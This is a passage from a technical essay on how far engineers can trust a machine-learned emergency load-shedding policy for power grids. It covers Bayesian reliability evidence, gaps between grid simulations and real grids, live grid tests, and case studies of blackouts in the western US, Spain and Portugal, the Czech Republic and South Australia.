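An operator would not install a policy without already having some reason to trust it. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor expresses that trust as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and then updates it with the test results. But a full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and an assessor who chooses the curve for convenience may add optimism that no evidence supports.

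Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states only what the evidence can support, such as a confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal $\varepsilon$. The method then considers every prior that fits this statement and reports the least favourable result. Zhao and colleagues developed a version for driverless cars. With no failures in $n$ activations, the guaranteed confidence that the failure rate is at most $p$ is

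$$c = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Under the least favourable prior, the good policies barely meet the goal and all the others are slightly worse than $p$, where they are hardest to detect. With a goal of 0.1 percent and a required rate of 1 percent, the formula gives the following results.

| Initial confidence that the policy meets the goal | Clean activations needed for 95% confidence in a rate of 1% or less | Time at two a year |
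|---|---|---|
| 50% | 326 | 163 years |
| 80% | 173 | 87 years |
| 90% | 83 | 42 years |
| 95% | 0 | none |

Most of an assessor's final confidence comes from the initial figure. Someone who starts at 80 percent reaches only 83 percent after 12 clean years. Assessors who start with different figures also converge slowly. After 83 successes, one who started at 90 percent is at 95 percent, and one who started at 50 percent is at 68 percent.

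The argument therefore depends on what could justify starting at 90 percent. Zhao and colleagues have in mind simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, and the track record of systems verified the same way. This favours giving the learned policy limited authority, because much of the confidence then comes from a cap on load shedding and from unchanged relays. A certificate for the network could also help, but an engineer who is 80 percent sure that the grid model is accurate enough cannot get 95 percent confidence from a proof about the model alone.

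The calculation also assumes that activations are independent. Salako and Muhammad (2025) warn in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that small departures from independence can change the result a lot. They add that a prior that is conservative for one question may not be conservative for another, so an operator cannot use one pessimistic prior for every question.

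### Borrowing experience from other grids

If 20 grids each had two activations a year, together they would collect 299 in seven and a half years. Their records could be pooled if they all ran the same policy and faced similar emergencies. But the load-shedding policies tested so far were each trained on a model of one grid, so each new grid would probably need its own training and end up with a different policy.

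The shared record would then be evidence about the training method. Littlewood and Strigini show that such evidence builds up slowly. If a method has produced a good system in each of $n$ attempts, and the assessor started with no opinion, the chance that the next attempt will succeed is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten good policies on ten grids, the eleventh still has a one-in-twelve chance of not being good enough. The calculation also treats the eleventh grid as similar to the others, and Littlewood and Strigini say that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

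A cautious assessor can still give partial credit for evidence from earlier conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving. If the assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 clean winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off. With 200 clean summer scenarios, adding 1,000 winter ones raises the guaranteed confidence from 84 percent to only 90 percent.

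That exchange rate depends on the numbers in the example and would not carry over to power grids. The car's software also stayed the same in the example, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes to future work. Someone would have to argue that a new grid is no harder to stabilize in an emergency than the earlier ones, which is difficult if the new grid has less inertia or more air conditioners.

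### Testing rare cases on purpose

Engineers can also simulate rare emergencies instead of waiting centuries for them to occur. Suppose one emergency in a hundred is severe. A grid with two emergencies a year would take about 15,000 years to experience 299 severe ones, but a simulator can run them all in an afternoon. If the policy handles all 299, engineers can conclude with 95 percent confidence that it fails in less than 1 percent of severe emergencies, which is fewer than one in 10,000 of all emergencies.

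Engineers calculate how much severe emergencies add to a policy's overall failure rate by multiplying its failure rate in those emergencies by the share of all emergencies that are severe. A short record is a poor guide to that share. Suppose the policy fails in a fifth of severe emergencies. If those make up 1 percent of all emergencies, they add 0.2 percentage points to the overall failure rate, but if they make up 5 percent, they add a full point.

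Deliberate testing also covers only the severe cases that engineers can describe in advance. They can remove generators from the model and make faults last longer, but they may not think of a previously unseen interaction between protection schemes. As in any simulation, the results are only as accurate as the grid model.

### The largest blackouts are the least represented

The zero-failure formula counts every activation equally, but blackouts differ enormously in size. For many quantities, such as human height, extreme values are so rare that they hardly affect the total. Blackout sizes have a heavy tail, which means that large events become rarer only slowly as size increases. Above some minimum size $s_0$, the chance that a blackout exceeds size $s$ roughly follows a power law:

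$$P(S>s) = \left(\frac{s}{s_0}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

Carreras and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ at about 1 for load lost in western grid blackouts, starting at 260 megawatts. With $\alpha = 1$, raising the size threshold tenfold leaves a tenth as many blackouts. Out of 100 blackouts above 300 megawatts, about 90 would be below 3,000, nine would be between 3,000 and 30,000, and one would be above 30,000. Together, the nine would cut off as much load as the 90. Carreras and colleagues concluded that in the western grid, blackouts of more than 1,000 megawatts carry more risk than medium-sized ones.

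A record of 24 events drawn from this distribution would have a 79 percent chance of containing none of the one-in-a-hundred cases. The policy could therefore have a clean record even if it would fail in every one of those cases.

The exact shape of the tail is uncertain. In *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, Ahmad and Dobson (2025) studied outage costs in the local networks of five US utilities and found values of $\alpha$ from 0.73 to 1.47. When $\alpha$ is 1 or less, the mathematical distribution has no finite average. Real blackouts have a maximum size, so their average cost is finite, but for four of the five utilities, estimating the average cost of a large event with reasonable accuracy would take at least 100 times as many events as they had.

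*Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) reports that, when blackouts are measured by customers affected, methods that focus on the tail point to a finite average. It attributes the tail to city sizes, which follow a similar law. In *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009), a power law describes only 15 percent of events when they are measured by energy not supplied, and fewer than 10 percent when they are measured by power lost. These findings weaken the claim that averages are meaningless, but large events would still matter a great deal. Even if $\alpha$ were 1.2, blackouts of 3,000 to 30,000 megawatts would account for 63 percent as much lost load as those of 300 to 3,000 megawatts.

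Blackout size is also an imperfect measure of how hard an emergency was to control, because it depends partly on how well the existing schemes responded. A better controller could turn some large blackouts into small ones. It could also make large blackouts more likely, since Carreras and colleagues note that some measures that prevent small blackouts can have this effect, sometimes after a delay.

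This complicates the plan of raising a policy's limit as its record grows. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version for driverless cars, called confidence bootstrapping, in which a staged rollout limits the early risk while evidence from safe operation accumulates. On a grid, an operator might set the limit at 300 megawatts and raise it to 600 after ten clean years. But nearly all of the 20 or so emergencies in that time would probably be small, and would provide little evidence of how the policy handles a large one.

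## Can simulation replace trials on the real grid?

Simulated emergencies can make up for a short record of real ones only if the real grid responds as the simulated one does, and in several major disturbances it did not. Engineers do run some large tests on live grids, so skeptics are only partly right that engineers cannot check a policy there before relying on it.

### What a grid model contains

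A dynamic model combines two sets of equations. One describes the network and gives the voltages and power flows at each instant. The other describes whatever takes time to change, such as each generator's speed and the outputs of the governor that adjusts its turbine and the exciter that controls its voltage. Engineers know the network fairly well because they can calculate a line's behavior from its length and construction. They can also test a large generator on its own and compare the results with its model.

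Customers' loads are much harder to model. A single load in the model may stand for tens of thousands of appliances and machines, and the mix changes with the hour and the weather. Many models use a simple formula:

$$P = P_0\left(\frac{V}{V_0}\right)^{n}$$

Here $P_0$ is the power drawn at the normal voltage $V_0$. An electric heater has $n = 2$, so it draws 81 percent of its usual power when voltage falls to 90 percent. A load with $n = 1$ draws 90 percent, and a computer's power supply, with $n$ close to 0, draws nearly 100 percent. If $n$ is set too high, demand falls more in the simulation than it would on the real grid, so the simulation understates the strain on the grid. Papadopoulos and colleagues used $n = 2$ for every load in their nine-node grid. No single value of $n$ fits an air-conditioner motor, because its power draw responds differently to voltage once it stalls.

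Engineers can tune a load model to reproduce a past event, but the model predicts future behavior "only in principle, and not in detail", according to slides from NASPI (2013), an industry group for high-speed grid measurement.

Other gaps exist because the information is split among many owners. Solar farms and batteries connect through inverters, whose behavior depends on software that the manufacturer may not share. Protection settings are spread across thousands of devices and many companies. Grid operators mostly see rooftop solar as lower demand, so its sudden loss looks like customers switching things on. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) lists the lack of realistic data on adverse conditions and remedial action schemes among the obstacles to validating AI tools.

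Planners and control rooms often use different models of the same grid, and the two gave conflicting results for the 2011 blackout. Planning models usually treat a substation as a single point, so they cannot simulate a switch opening inside it. In one European case, a switch joining two halves of a substation opened. Power shifted onto other lines and overloaded them, and the grid split in two within 20 seconds.

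### The stable simulation of an unstable grid

The best-documented failure of a grid model happened on 10 August 1996. A 500-kilovolt line in the Pacific Northwest sagged close to a tree and short-circuited. Five minutes later, faulty protection began disconnecting thirteen generators at the McNary hydroelectric plant. Power and voltage started to swing about once every four seconds, and the lines from Oregon to California disconnected 75 seconds after the first generator. The western grid broke into four islands, affecting 7.49 million customers.

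In *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (1999), Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt ran the same sequence of events through the standard model that western utilities used. All three worked for the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that runs much of the Northwest's high-voltage grid. In their simulation, the swings died away, the voltage held, and the frequency dipped only 60 percent as far as it did in the real outage.

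Engineers describe such swings by a damping ratio $\zeta$. Each swing is $e^{-2\pi\zeta/\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}}$ times the size of the one before, so swings shrink if $\zeta$ is positive and grow if it is negative. The standard model gave a positive ratio, but the ratio recorded shortly before the breakup was −7.62 percent, so each swing was about 62 percent larger than the last.

Kosterev and colleagues had to change five parts of the model before it matched the recordings.

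| Part of the model | In the standard model | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-current line to southern California | Simplified controls held its power constant | Detailed controls, under which its power swung once voltage fell |
| Automatic adjustment of output at three hydro plants | Missing | Plants raised output and loaded lines that were already stressed |
| Large steam turbines | Responded soon after frequency fell | No immediate response |
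| Voltage controls at hydro plants on the lower Columbia River | Missing | Included, with limits on generators' voltage support |
| Loads in the Northwest and Canada | $n = 1$ | A mix of motors and other loads |

The corrected model gave a damping ratio of −6.35 percent just before the breakup and closely matched the measured voltages, the frequency and the odd behavior of the direct-current line. But after the first four changes the simulated grid was still steadier than the real one, so the engineers changed the loads to improve the fit. This showed that they could use the model to explain the blackout once they knew what had happened, which is much easier than predicting it.

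The western grid's coordinating council responded by requiring power plants to undergo performance tests, with updates every five years, according to CIGRE US National Committee's *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015). Regular checks matter because models also go out of date. Allen and Kosterev (2013), in *Use of PMUs for System Model Validation*, warn that new loads and generators make a model drift from the real grid, and that many small errors can add up to a large one. These tests correct the parts a model already has but are less likely to reveal a part that nobody has thought to include.

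### Solar farms that misread the frequency

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire in southern California caused a series of short circuits on high-voltage lines. Protection equipment cleared all of them normally. After one that lasted about 42 milliseconds, the grid lost nearly 1,200 megawatts of solar power, although the short circuit had not disconnected any of the solar farms.

NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) attributes about 700 megawatts of the loss to inverters that measured a frequency below 57 hertz and disconnected. The real frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz. An inverter estimates frequency from how fast the voltage wave advances, and a short circuit can make the wave jump. At 60 hertz, the wave moves through 360 degrees in a sixtieth of a second. If it jumps back by 20 degrees in that time, it seems to have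 moved only 340 degrees, which gives a reading of 56.7 hertz. These inverters disconnected after 10 milliseconds, before the false reading could pass.

Another 450 megawatts of output stopped because voltage had dropped below 90 percent of normal, and that output recovered over about two minutes. Manufacturers could not yet explain the loss of roughly 100 megawatts more. The problem was partly due to the wording of a NERC standard, which listed "instantaneous trip" beside 57 hertz. Manufacturers read this as requiring disconnection, but it was meant only to permit it.

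Simulators that cover a whole grid usually track the size and angle of the voltage, not the shape of the wave. Such a simulator could not reproduce the false reading unless someone had added a rule for it, and few people would have known to add one before Blue Cut. When the local utility and the California grid operator looked for similar losses, they found eleven between August 2016 and May 2017.

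The problem continued after it was discovered. NERC (2021) reported that a normally cleared fault near Odessa, Texas, in May 2021 led to the loss of over 1,100 megawatts of solar power at sites up to 200 miles away. A larger loss followed near Odessa in June 2022. After solar farms in Utah dropped out in April 2023, NERC's *2023 Southwest UT Disturbance Report* called such losses a significant risk to reliability. WECC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* describes four more losses in the western grid between March and June 2024, ranging from 532 to 1,046 megawatts. Three of these also involved wind farms, and two involved batteries.

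### Data centres that leave together

Large customers can disconnect just as suddenly. A data centre has batteries and generators that take over when grid voltage dips, and some sites stay on backup power after several dips in quick succession. In July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load in Virginia, on the PJM grid, switched to backup power after repeated faults on one line. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) reports that data centres dropped about 3,000 megawatts of load from PJM within seconds in 2026.

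If a load-shedding policy's simulator kept data centres connected through every fault, the policy might order more load shedding just as data centres were disconnecting thousands of megawatts on their own. Frequency or voltage could then rise too high.

Fixed schemes are exposed to the same surprises because engineers set them using similar models, but some depend less on the model. A UFLS relay set to 49 hertz acts at 49 hertz whatever made the frequency fall. A network trained to infer the grid's state from 110 measurements may be misled more badly by a pattern that never occurred in training. But it may also detect that voltage is recovering and not act, where a relay would. Only a test that includes such unexpected events can show which is more likely.

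### Wrong numbers and missing mechanisms

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that "reality gaps" always exist between models and real systems. Recorded gaps are much larger than the 10 percent change in air-conditioner parameters and the 1 percent measurement errors in their robustness tests. In 1996, the simulated dip in frequency was 40 percent too small. At Blue Cut, inverters misread the frequency by at least 2.8 hertz, or nearly 5 percent. If 1 percent is the standard deviation of a random error, a reading nearly 5 percent too low should occur about once in a million readings. Random errors also tend to cancel out over several readings, but the jump in the voltage wave misled many inverters at once.

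Mechanisms missing from a simulation are a bigger problem than the size of its errors. The 10 percent test changed a number in a model that already included stalling motors. At Blue Cut, the models did not include the mechanism behind the event.

The hypothetical region from the discussion of the 300-megawatt cap illustrates this. The region's turbines and demand make up 1,400 megawatts of a shortfall for each hertz that frequency falls. Suppose engineers are unsure of that number and test values from 1,000 to 1,800. In those tests, if a 1,200-megawatt power station disconnects and no relays act, frequency settles between 48.80 and 49.33 hertz. But suppose the fault that disconnects the power station also makes 1,200 megawatts of solar power drop out. Even if 1,400 is exactly right, frequency then heads for 48.29 hertz, well below the lowest frequency in the engineers' tests.

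Researchers often deal with uncertain models by randomising the simulator, a technique called domain randomisation. Each training episode uses a slightly different grid, and the program looks for a policy $\pi$ that does well across all of them:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[R(\pi,\xi)\big]$$

Here $\xi$ is a set of model parameters, $p$ is the distribution from which the program draws them, and $R$ is the total reward. People choose $p$, so training covers the errors they consider plausible. As in ordinary training, a good average score can hide failures in a few of the simulated grids.

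Randomisation could have covered some of what went wrong in 1996. The model already included steam turbines, so a program could have varied how many of them responded to falling frequency. But no setting of the standard model would have made the direct-current line swing, because the model left out the controls that caused the swing.

Engineers can partly get around this by randomising consequences instead of causes. After some simulated faults, the program could disconnect up to 1,500 megawatts of solar power, or 3,000 megawatts of data centres, without modelling why. The policy would then learn to cope with sudden losses, even from causes nobody has identified. This seems worth doing, but it has drawbacks. If one training fault in four brings an extra loss, the policy may learn to shed load early in case the loss comes, and needlessly disconnect customers after the other three. It may also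 learn to wait and see whether the loss comes, which uses up time. Engineers would also probably not think of disconnecting solar farms at random unless they had heard of Blue Cut.

### Real equipment on a simulated grid

One way to find mechanisms missing from a simulation is to replace part of it with real hardware. In a hardware-in-the-loop rig, a computer simulates the grid in real time and feeds the resulting voltages to a real controller or inverter. The device's response then goes back into the simulation.

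Inverter manufacturers did something similar after Blue Cut, although their test signals could not react to the inverters' output. They played recordings of the fault into their inverters, and one inverter model measured a frequency very close to its 57-hertz limit. This explained the largest part of the lost generation, and the manufacturer agreed to make its inverters wait five seconds before disconnecting for low frequency. A test with recorded faults could have exposed the flaw years earlier.

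A rig can show whether a learned policy's commands go out in time and what happens when a measurement arrives late or not at all. It gives good evidence about the equipment in the rig, but the rest of the grid is still simulated, so when the policy sheds load, the rig shows how the model's voltages respond. A few real inverters also have to represent thousands of inverters of many makes, with different settings.

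### Replay and shadow mode

Engineers can use recordings of real disturbances to test what a controller would decide without needing a grid model. Bonneville's engineers tried this with a system that could switch voltage-support equipment and disconnect hydroelectric generators using measurements from many substations. Taylor, Erickson and Wilson's *Reducing Blackout Risk by a Wide-Area Control System (WACS)* reports that the system was running in shadow mode on 14 June 2004, when a fault near Phoenix lasted almost 39 seconds and about 4,600 megawatts of generation disconnected. Power flow from Oregon to California swung from 2,650 to 5,500 megawatts, and voltage near the state border fell from 548 to 443 kilovolts.

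During the live run, a link to another utility was down, and the system that gathered the measurements waited a second for data that never came. WACS therefore issued its commands more than a second later than its designers intended, which could make them useless in an emergency this fast. WACS used rules written by engineers, but shadow mode could reveal similar faults in a trial of a learned policy.

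The engineers then replayed the recordings without that delay and adjusted some settings. With the simpler of its two algorithms, WACS would have switched voltage-support equipment about 0.4 seconds before voltage reached its lowest point, and disconnected generators about 0.2 seconds before. Although this timing looks good, the voltage in a recording keeps falling regardless of what WACS does. On the real grid, the first action would have raised the voltage, perhaps by enough to make the second unnecessary. The grid also survived that day without WACS, so we cannot tell from the recording whether disconnecting some 900 megawatts of generation would have been wise. Taylor and colleagues believe that the lines to California would have become unstable if they had been somewhat more heavily loaded, and they planned to estimate the benefit by simulation.

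Shadow mode can show the effect of a controller's choice when that choice matches what was done on the grid. In November 2004, a power plant in New Mexico lost all five of its units, or 2,060 megawatts. WACS decided not to act, nobody acted on its behalf, and its designers judged that decision correct. Similarly, if a learned policy and a fixed scheme order the same action, the record shows how the grid responded to it. If they disagree, the record can't show how the grid would have responded to the policy's action, which is when an operator most needs to know whether the policy is better.

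Engineers can also rebuild a recorded event in a simulator and change the action, as investigators did after the 2011 blackout. WECC lists such "what if" studies as one of the two purposes of its model validation, alongside checking the model's accuracy. These studies estimate the effect of the changed action more convincingly than an untested simulation does. But a match with the recording supports the model only for the events that took place, and a different action could involve equipment that played no part in them.

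### Switching on a 1,400-megawatt brake

Staged tests measure the effect directly. The Bonneville Power Administration owns a dynamic brake at Chief Joseph in Washington State that can absorb 1,400 megawatts, more than a large nuclear reactor produces. In an emergency, it switches on for about half a second (Bonneville Power Administration, 2009). Since 1999, Bonneville has also switched it on in annual tests while instruments across the western grid recorded the response.

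These tests let engineers try a new controller on the live grid. *PDCI Damping Controller Test Results and Project Summary* (Schoenwald, Pierre and colleagues, 2019) describes a controller that calms north–south swings by slightly raising and lowering the power on the direct-current line to California. Between 2016 and 2018, engineers ran six pairs of tests. In each pair they switched on the brake twice, three to ten minutes apart, once with the controller working and once without it. The grid hardly changes in so short a time, so the difference between the two responses is good evidence of the controller's effect. In the 2016 tests, it raised the damping ratio of the main swing from 11.5 to 16.0 percent, according to the Department of Energy (2017). Each swing was then about 36 percent as large as the one before, instead of 48 percent.

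The engineers first sent small 20-megawatt signals down the line with the controller disconnected, and used the grid's response to calculate how the controller would behave once connected. Later measurements agreed closely with the calculation. From the same data, they estimated that the controller would probably become unstable at a strength of 28 on their scale. They never tested it above 21 and recommended 9 to 12. In the summer of 2018 they let it run unattended for a month, starting with a cap of 25 megawatts instead of the 125 allowed in the brake tests.

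Live testing can also reveal harm that designers did not expect. An earlier version of the idea, tried in the 1970s, reduced the swings it targeted but made others worse.

The Bonneville Power Administration has even staged faults. After a $370 million refurbishment of the northern end of the direct-current line, line crews short-circuited the 500-kilovolt line with a fuse wire on a rope. The equipment recovered as intended, but a new fault locator placed the fault about 15 miles beyond the end of the line. In the agency's *Putting BPAs newest asset to the test*, the project's manager calls such tests risky and very rare, but invaluable.

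So engineers can test some emergency actions on a live grid. They could test a learned policy for the Chief Joseph brake in much the same way, by switching on the brake at the times and for the durations the policy selects and comparing the grid's response with the simulator's prediction. A large mismatch would be a good reason to stop. Load shedding is harder to test because it cuts off customers, though a utility could start with large industrial sites that agree to take part.

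The small-signal method would be less useful for such a policy. The damping controller responds to every small swing in proportion to its size, so engineers can learn how it works from small disturbances. An emergency policy should do nothing in response to a small disturbance, so testing it at 20 megawatts would give engineers little evidence of what it would do at 2,000.

The grid can also behave differently under stress. In the 2016 to 2018 tests, the direct-current line followed its commands quickly and precisely. In August 1996, the same line, with older equipment, had made the swings worse because falling voltage pushed its converters to their limits and changed how its controls worked, which a test at normal voltage would not have revealed.

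Bonneville Power Administration keeps its tests well away from such conditions. Its *PDCI Probing and Chief Joseph Brake Test Plan* (2025) allows them only when the grid is operating normally and monitors show no oscillations. The damping ratio of the main north–south swing must be above 9 percent, or above 5 percent if the link between British Columbia and Alberta is out of service. If a disturbance occurs while engineers are sending test signals, they must stop at once. In 1996, the damping ratio was already close to zero when the swings began.

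## How well have existing automatic schemes performed?

Engineers cannot stage a real collapse to test any emergency control scheme, whether fixed or learned. They trust fixed schemes partly because these have acted in many real emergencies, while no learned policy is known to have acted in one. But fixed schemes have also failed seriously, including in the worst European blackout in more than 20 years.

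### How voltage can run away upwards

On 28 April 2025, about 55 million people in Spain, Portugal and a small part of France lost power. Major blackouts usually involve voltage or frequency that is too low, according to *The Iberian Blackout* (2025), but this one began with voltage that was too high. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate. The panel's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) calls the blackout the first of its kind on the European grid.

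The cause lies in reactive power, the energy that flows back and forth between power stations and the electric and magnetic fields around lines, motors and other equipment. It does no useful work, but equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. Operators have to balance it locally because it does not travel well over long distances.

A power line both supplies and absorbs reactive power. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains that the amount it supplies grows with the square of its voltage $V$, and the amount it absorbs grows with the square of its current $I$. The net supply is therefore

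$$Q = aV^2 - bI^2$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the line. Suppose a busy line supplies 100 units and absorbs 100. If its current halves, it absorbs only 25, and the surplus of 75 pushes the voltage up. If voltage then rises by 5 percent, the line supplies 110 units instead of 100, which pushes it up further. Anything that takes power off the lines therefore tends to raise the voltage, and that includes disconnecting customers.

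### A set response with a side effect

Wind and solar plants were producing about 70 percent of Spain's electricity that day. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. Responding to voltage changes was mainly the job of conventional power stations, and only ten were available to do it. One in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports that the Spanish operator replaced it overnight but decided in the morning that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day.

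At 12:03, power and voltage began to swing about once every 1.6 seconds. The controls of a renewable power plant caused these swings, which lasted five minutes. At 12:19 a slower swing began, in which generators in Spain and Portugal moved against those in eastern Europe. The Spanish and French operators followed their protocol for such events by reconnecting lines in Spain, reducing the flow to France, and setting a direct-current link between the two countries to carry constant power.

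The swings died away, but the voltage rose. Reconnecting ten lines spread the power over more lines, and cutting exports reduced the total power, so each line carried less current and absorbed less reactive power. Operators had also disconnected shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage dipped during the swings. In one ten-minute period they disconnected 17 reactors and reconnected five lines, according to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). EPRI is an American research institute, and two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for its review.

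Supporters of learned policies can fairly object that this protocol took too little account of the grid's existing shortage of ways to hold voltage down. UKERC suggests that operators recheck such procedures as their grids change, but they could hardly have done so during the event. EPRI notes that control-room software typically recalculates the risks every five to 15 minutes, so a rapid series of switching actions can leave operators relying on outdated results.

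### The last 90 seconds

By 12:32 the swings had stopped, and voltages on Spain's 400-kilovolt grid had settled below 420 kilovolts, within the Spanish limit of 435. The grid collapsed less than a minute and a half later.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large wind and solar plants reduced output by about 500 MW and absorbed less reactive power; small generators disconnected |
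| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation disconnected near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar generation began disconnecting in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency fell, Spain and Portugal began to lose step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding started |
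| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link, which was still exporting power to France, disconnected |

The plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage and made the next loss more likely. Some should have stayed connected longer. The panel found that many protection settings were inconsistent with the rules or with what the grid needed. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the final report, adds that some plants disconnected instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief voltage spike pass.

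When frequency fell, relays in both countries disconnected customers as designed. Their designers had expected a shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers did ease the shortage, but it also unloaded the lines and removed equipment that absorbed reactive power. Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain* reported the Spanish government investigation's conclusion that load shedding may have added to the voltage rise.

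Load shedding did not cause the blackout, though. Bialek says it made the overvoltage worse, but that the investigation found blocking it would not have saved the grid. The panel's simulations also showed that even much more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe. Portugal took about 12 hours to restore its grid and Spain about 16, partly because several attempts to restart regions from their own power stations failed.

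The companies involved disagree about what was mainly to blame, and they have reasons to. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, blames power plants that disconnected too early or absorbed too little reactive power (*The SO presents its report*, 2025). EPRI's review for the power companies puts more weight on the operator's lack of fast voltage control and reliance on manual switching. The panel's findings support parts of both accounts. In April 2026, Spain's competition regulator opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and the large power companies.

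### The reactors that nobody could connect in time

At 12:32, about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use. Operators had to connect the rest by hand and did not have enough time. According to the panel's simulations, more reactive power reserves could have prevented the cascade, so the unused reactors might have helped prevent it.

Other countries switch such equipment automatically. EPRI reports that France does so for about half of its devices. When a short circuit in Sweden lasted an extremely long seven seconds in 2022, 35 devices switched on or off automatically in quick succession, and EPRI credits them with helping to prevent a collapse. The Iberian panel recommended automatic control of reactors, and this part of the Iberian event is good evidence for giving people less to do in an emergency.

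It is weaker evidence for a learned policy. An engineer can program a relay to connect a reactor when voltage passes a set level, and anyone can check that setting later. The panel said its solutions were already technically feasible, and none of them depends on machine learning.

A simple threshold might still have acted late. When the transformer near Granada disconnected, voltage on its 400-kilovolt side was 417.9 kilovolts, so a relay there set to 420 kilovolts would not yet have connected anything. Such a relay might have helped in the 19 seconds before the next large loss, near Badajoz, where the last readings were between 429.9 and 434 kilovolts. A controller that followed the voltage at many substations might have recognised the trend sooner. Engineers could also make the relay respond to how fast voltage is rising, but researchers turn to training for problems like choosing one rule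 that works across many grid conditions.

A learned policy might have been most useful before 12:32. The second period of oscillation ended at 12:22, and in the almost ten minutes that followed, software could have estimated each reactor's effect and advised operators which to reconnect first. Operators did reconnect some reactors in that time, and ENTSO-E says this helped to steady the voltage.

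### Would a learned policy have stopped the collapse?

The reward for Huang and colleagues' load-shedding policy penalises low voltage and load shedding but not high voltage. If voltage were 8 percent above normal at every node the policy monitors, which means 432 kilovolts on a 400-kilovolt grid, shedding load would incur a penalty and doing nothing would incur none. The policy would therefore get the best possible score for doing nothing while power stations were disconnecting because of high voltage.

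The policy would be hard to predict because it was trained on recovery from low voltage. It might do nothing, or it might respond to the unfamiliar measurements by shedding load, its only available action, which would tend to raise the voltage further.

To handle high voltage, a policy that can only shed load would need new actions, such as connecting reactors or making power stations absorb more reactive power, as well as a penalty for high voltage in its reward. With the penalty alone, it would at best learn to leave customers connected, and the Iberian investigation found that this would not have prevented the blackout.

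The policy would also need a suitable simulator. If the simulated plants all stayed connected up to 435 kilovolts, as the rules intended, training would teach the policy that it could wait before acting. The real grid had much less margin. Rooftop solar panels were also disconnecting as voltage rose. Bialek reports that the investigating panel never established why most of the generation lost between 12:33:17 and 12:33:18 had disconnected. Nobody could have built that unknown cause into a simulator beforehand, though training with random disconnections might have helped.

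This test is a little unfair to Huang and colleagues, who designed their policy for stalled air conditioners. Relays designed for low frequency did no better. A policy trained to control reactors might have prevented the blackout in Spain. But its designers would first have had to anticipate overvoltage, and then they could also have installed automatic reactors.

### When load shedding works and when it is too slow

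Under-frequency load shedding has a better record when the problem is a shortage of power. On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line in Great Britain. An offshore wind farm and a gas power station lost output almost at once, and many small generators also disconnected. Frequency fell to 48.8 hertz more than a minute later, after the gas power station lost more output. The first block of load-shedding relays then disconnected over a million customers, while the rest of the country kept its power. The decline stopped, and frequency was back to normal within a few minutes. UKERC puts the disconnected customers' outage at nearly an hour.

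The relays had time to work because the shortage was small compared with the whole British grid. A region that has just separated from its neighbours can be in a much worse position, as happened in the Czech Republic on 4 July 2025. ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in Czech Republic on 4 July 2025* (2025) reports that at 11:51 a wire on a 400-kilovolt line broke at a loose coupling. Soon afterwards, a defective relay on a valve motor led to the shutdown of a large coal unit in the same part of the country. Other lines and transformers became overloaded as they brought in the missing power.

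This went on for almost eight minutes. At 11:59:44, an operator disconnected one badly overloaded line. Three seconds later, a relay opened an overloaded connection at a substation, and the last remaining link opened within a tenth of a second. The affected area was now cut off from the rest of the grid and about 1,800 megawatts short of power.

All six steps of the separated area's load-shedding scheme activated and disconnected 766 megawatts. Even instant disconnection would have left the area more than 1,000 megawatts short. Frequency fell at up to 3.5 hertz per second, passed all six thresholds within 0.3 seconds, and 0.14 seconds later reached the level at which generators disconnect automatically. The area collapsed within 0.78 seconds of separating. About a million homes and businesses lost power, according to OSW's *Czech Republic without power* (2025), and most had it back within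 six hours.

Something similar happened in South Australia on 28 September 2016. Storms, including tornadoes, brought down transmission lines and caused a series of voltage dips. Several wind farms had a protection setting, unknown to the grid operator, that reduced their output after a certain number of dips. They cut output by 456 megawatts in a few seconds. The main link to the neighbouring state of Victoria then took on too much power and disconnected. Frequency fell at about 6 hertz per second, fast enough to drop from 49 hertz to 47 in a third of a second. The relays could not disconnect enough load in that time, and almost the entire state lost power.

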